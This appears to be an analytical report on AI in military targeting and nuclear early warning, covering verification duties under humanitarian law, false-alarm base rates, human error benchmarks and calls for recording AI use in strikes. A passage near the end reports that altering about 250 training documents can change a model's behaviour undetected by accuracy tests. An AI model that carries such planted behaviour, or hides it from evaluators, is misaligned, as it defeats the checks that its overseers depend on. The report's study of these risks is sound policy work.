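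The rule on doubt doesn't translate into a percentage either. Lawyers generally don't read it as requiring certainty, which soldiers seldom have. But a system's accuracy is measured over many cases, and the officer has to judge one person on all the available evidence. An officer who knows only that a man's name is on a list with 90 per cent precision, and who could easily find out more, has verified very little. Correct identification is also only one legal test. An attack on a genuine target is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

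Blanchard and Bruun report that states broadly agree people may use automated tools to inform these judgements within limits, but dispute the exact terms. One open question is whether relying on probabilistic advice weakens duties that depend on the particular situation. Another is whether Article 36, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons and clearly covers autonomous ones, also covers software that only advises. The ICRC argues that it does if the software influences how forces use weapons.

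Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) criticizes armed forces for using targeting tools without transparent testing. This makes it harder to comply with the law, because officers who don't know a tool's error rate can't judge how thoroughly to verify its proposals.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that the debate over the school in Minab has focused too narrowly on whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. The duty to verify supports this view, since it applies to the planners whatever the source of the error. They had received an alert that their intelligence was old, and the play area was visible on Google Earth, so it seems they could have checked more. The unpublished investigation may show how much time they had.

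An accuracy of 85 per cent is therefore far too low for a strike based only on the software's alarm, although such software may help staff choose which places to investigate. Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed for an article in Air Force Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, even though Ukraine has strong reasons to automate.

### Warning of nuclear attack

Nuclear warning combines the most severe consequences of error with the lowest base rate of real attacks. A government would have about 15 minutes to make a decision in an attack by intercontinental missiles, according to Hruby and Miller (2021) in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) writes that a missile may reach its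 target in as little as eight minutes. Launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If the attack is real, a government that waits may lose some of its weapons, though missiles on submarines at sea would probably survive.

Suppose an attack comes once a century, or on one day in 36,500, and a system classifies each day with 85 per cent accuracy. It would raise about 55 false alarms a year, and the chance that any one alarm was real would be about one in 6,400. It would take nine independent alarms to raise that chance to 99 per cent, and few people would think even that enough. The satellites and ground radars now in use provide only two kinds of evidence.

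Developers can't simply train a better model, because no recordings of a nuclear attack exist. They have recordings of missile tests, but Hruby and Miller expect them to need simulated launches for newer and less tested missiles. Data is particularly scarce for hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight. Warning systems also fail rarely, so developers would have to invent examples of failures, and they can only invent the ones they think of. Before sunlight on clouds caused a false alarm in 1983, they might not have thought to include it. Nobody can check a model's calibration for real attacks either, because there have been none.

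A human check is harder in nuclear warning than in most uses. Hruby and Miller point out that people may be unable to notice an AI system's error or work out their own answer in the time available. They still think AI could make today's warning systems safer if governments manage the risks. It could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches from the same site, or detect that a sensor is failing. Faster analysis would also give leaders more time. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, urges governments to use that time to deliberate rather than to respond sooner, and to make sure warning systems still work without AI.

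Publicly stated American plans take this approach. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect warning systems to use AI to combine sensor data, partly to reduce false alarms. They note that US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, calls AI central to modernising the system but has said that human judgement will remain the final authority on nuclear use.

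Sankaran proposes using AI for the narrower task of finding reasons why an alert might be false. Developers would train it on past false alerts and sensor failures. The idea comes from two decisions in 1983, one by Stanislav Petrov and the other by Leonard Perroots, an American general who didn't recommend raising US readiness when parts of the Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise. An official review later called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Sankaran wants leaders to have a better basis for such restraint than instinct.

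This is attractive because the software's mistakes would usually be less dangerous. If it failed to recognise a false alert, leaders would be in roughly the same position as today. If it wrongly dismissed a real attack, they might lose the chance to launch before the missiles landed, but they might still be able to retaliate.

The proposal has two weaknesses. The first is that there are few past false alerts to learn from, and the best-known ones had quite different causes, so the next may resemble none of them. The second is that leaders would have more reason to believe an alert whenever the software found nothing wrong with it. If the software recognised 85 per cent of false alerts and wrongly dismissed 15 per cent of real attacks, finding nothing wrong would raise the odds of a real attack by a factor of 5.7. Frightened leaders might raise their own estimate by much more than that. The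 software would be safer if it reported only specific causes that an officer can confirm, such as the angle of the sun on a satellite's sensor, and if training stressed that failing to find such a cause is little evidence of an attack.

### People as the benchmark

Some researchers object to judging AI against perfection, because the people who now do the work are often tired, rushed and wrong. Their best evidence is about human error and comes from CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. US forces in Afghanistan had assumed that the civilians they harmed were usually near a real target, but Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half of the cases the forces had mistaken civilians for the enemy.

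Confirmation bias, the tendency to read all evidence as support for what one already believes, is a problem as well as tiredness. Margulies (2023) discusses it in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* and cites the mistaken US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. According to the Air Force's inspector general, a lack of high-resolution video played a role in that strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of a report by the NSCAI, a US government commission, argues that increasingly accurate target recognition could reduce mistaken identity, provided the systems are properly designed and tested.

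Lewis and Ilachinski suggest using AI for alerts that make people stop, rather than for choosing whom to attack. Software could warn a drone crew that someone has walked into the target area, or that the car they are following is not the one they started with. It could also compare the latest picture with the one that planners used to estimate civilian deaths, or point out a red cross on a roof.

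The decision rule supports this kind of use even at modest accuracy, because a false alarm delays a strike instead of killing someone. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 planned strikes would endanger civilians the crew hasn't noticed. An alert that is 85 per cent accurate on both kinds of strike would correctly pause 51 of the 60 and needlessly pause 141 others. That is fewer than three needless pauses for each correct one, which is a small drawback unless troops are waiting for help. The remaining danger is that crews treat the lack of an alert as permission to strike, since nine of the strikes without one would still endanger civilians.

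The evidence that such alerts would work is weaker than the evidence that people make mistakes. Australia's forces found the recognition of protective symbols useful in field trials, but Lewis and Ilachinski report no measured reduction in deaths from any AI tool. They do show that changes based on CNA's analysis of incidents in Afghanistan, such as new guidance for air strikes and checkpoints, reduced civilian harm by 20 per cent within a year. They also found that armed forces were not buying equipment specifically to protect civilians.

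Khlaaf thinks current models should be nowhere near targeting. In an interview for PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), she cited accuracy as low as 30 per cent for Maven in some situations and averages as low as 50 per cent, which she compared to flipping a coin. She also cited the Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program. She told Democracy Now! that using systems that are 30 to 60 per cent accurate is not really different from indiscriminate targeting.

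Those comparisons go too far. An accuracy of 50 per cent is far better than guessing when there are dozens of vehicle types to choose from. If Maven's figures are detection rates, the errors are overlooked objects, and overlooking a truck doesn't cause a strike on a civilian. Estimating how many civilians a system endangers requires its precision and the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and neither figure is public. The Air Force trial dates from 2021 or earlier and the Maven figures from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well the models in use in late 2026 perform.

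Khlaaf's case is stronger where she points to missing evidence, since neither Maven nor its language models have an up-to-date public error rate. She says research has found general commercial models less accurate at military tasks than models built for those tasks, though she named no study in the interview. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf and West, 2024) adds that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems, and concludes that armed forces may need to keep those systems separate from commercial models. Khlaaf told PBS that, according to Anthropic, changing about 250 documents in the training data can be enough to alter a model's behaviour. An accuracy test may not reveal such tampering.

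Khlaaf also argues that if models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, as Anthropic's chief executive has said, they are too unreliable to advise people who will probably accept their proposals. This argument is most persuasive when reviewers have little time or no independent evidence.

The few public comparisons between people and machines disagree. Human analysts beat Maven at recognising objects, while the best planning tool in the Air Force's third experiment outperformed the human crews. Neither comparison involved choosing targets among civilians. Even a perfectly fair comparison of accuracy would not account for the pace of operations. If AI halved the share of strikes that harm civilians but let a force carry out ten times as many strikes, it would cause five times as many harmful ones. In Afghanistan, CNA tracked both the number of harmful incidents and their rate per operation,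 and judging AI fairly requires both measures too.

Armed forces would also have to record when they use AI. In February 2024 a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. According to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, a spokesperson now says the military has "no way of knowing" whether a particular strike used AI. Khlaaf says such a record would be trivial for engineers to add. With these records, analysts could use CNA's method to compare strikes that involved AI with those that did not.
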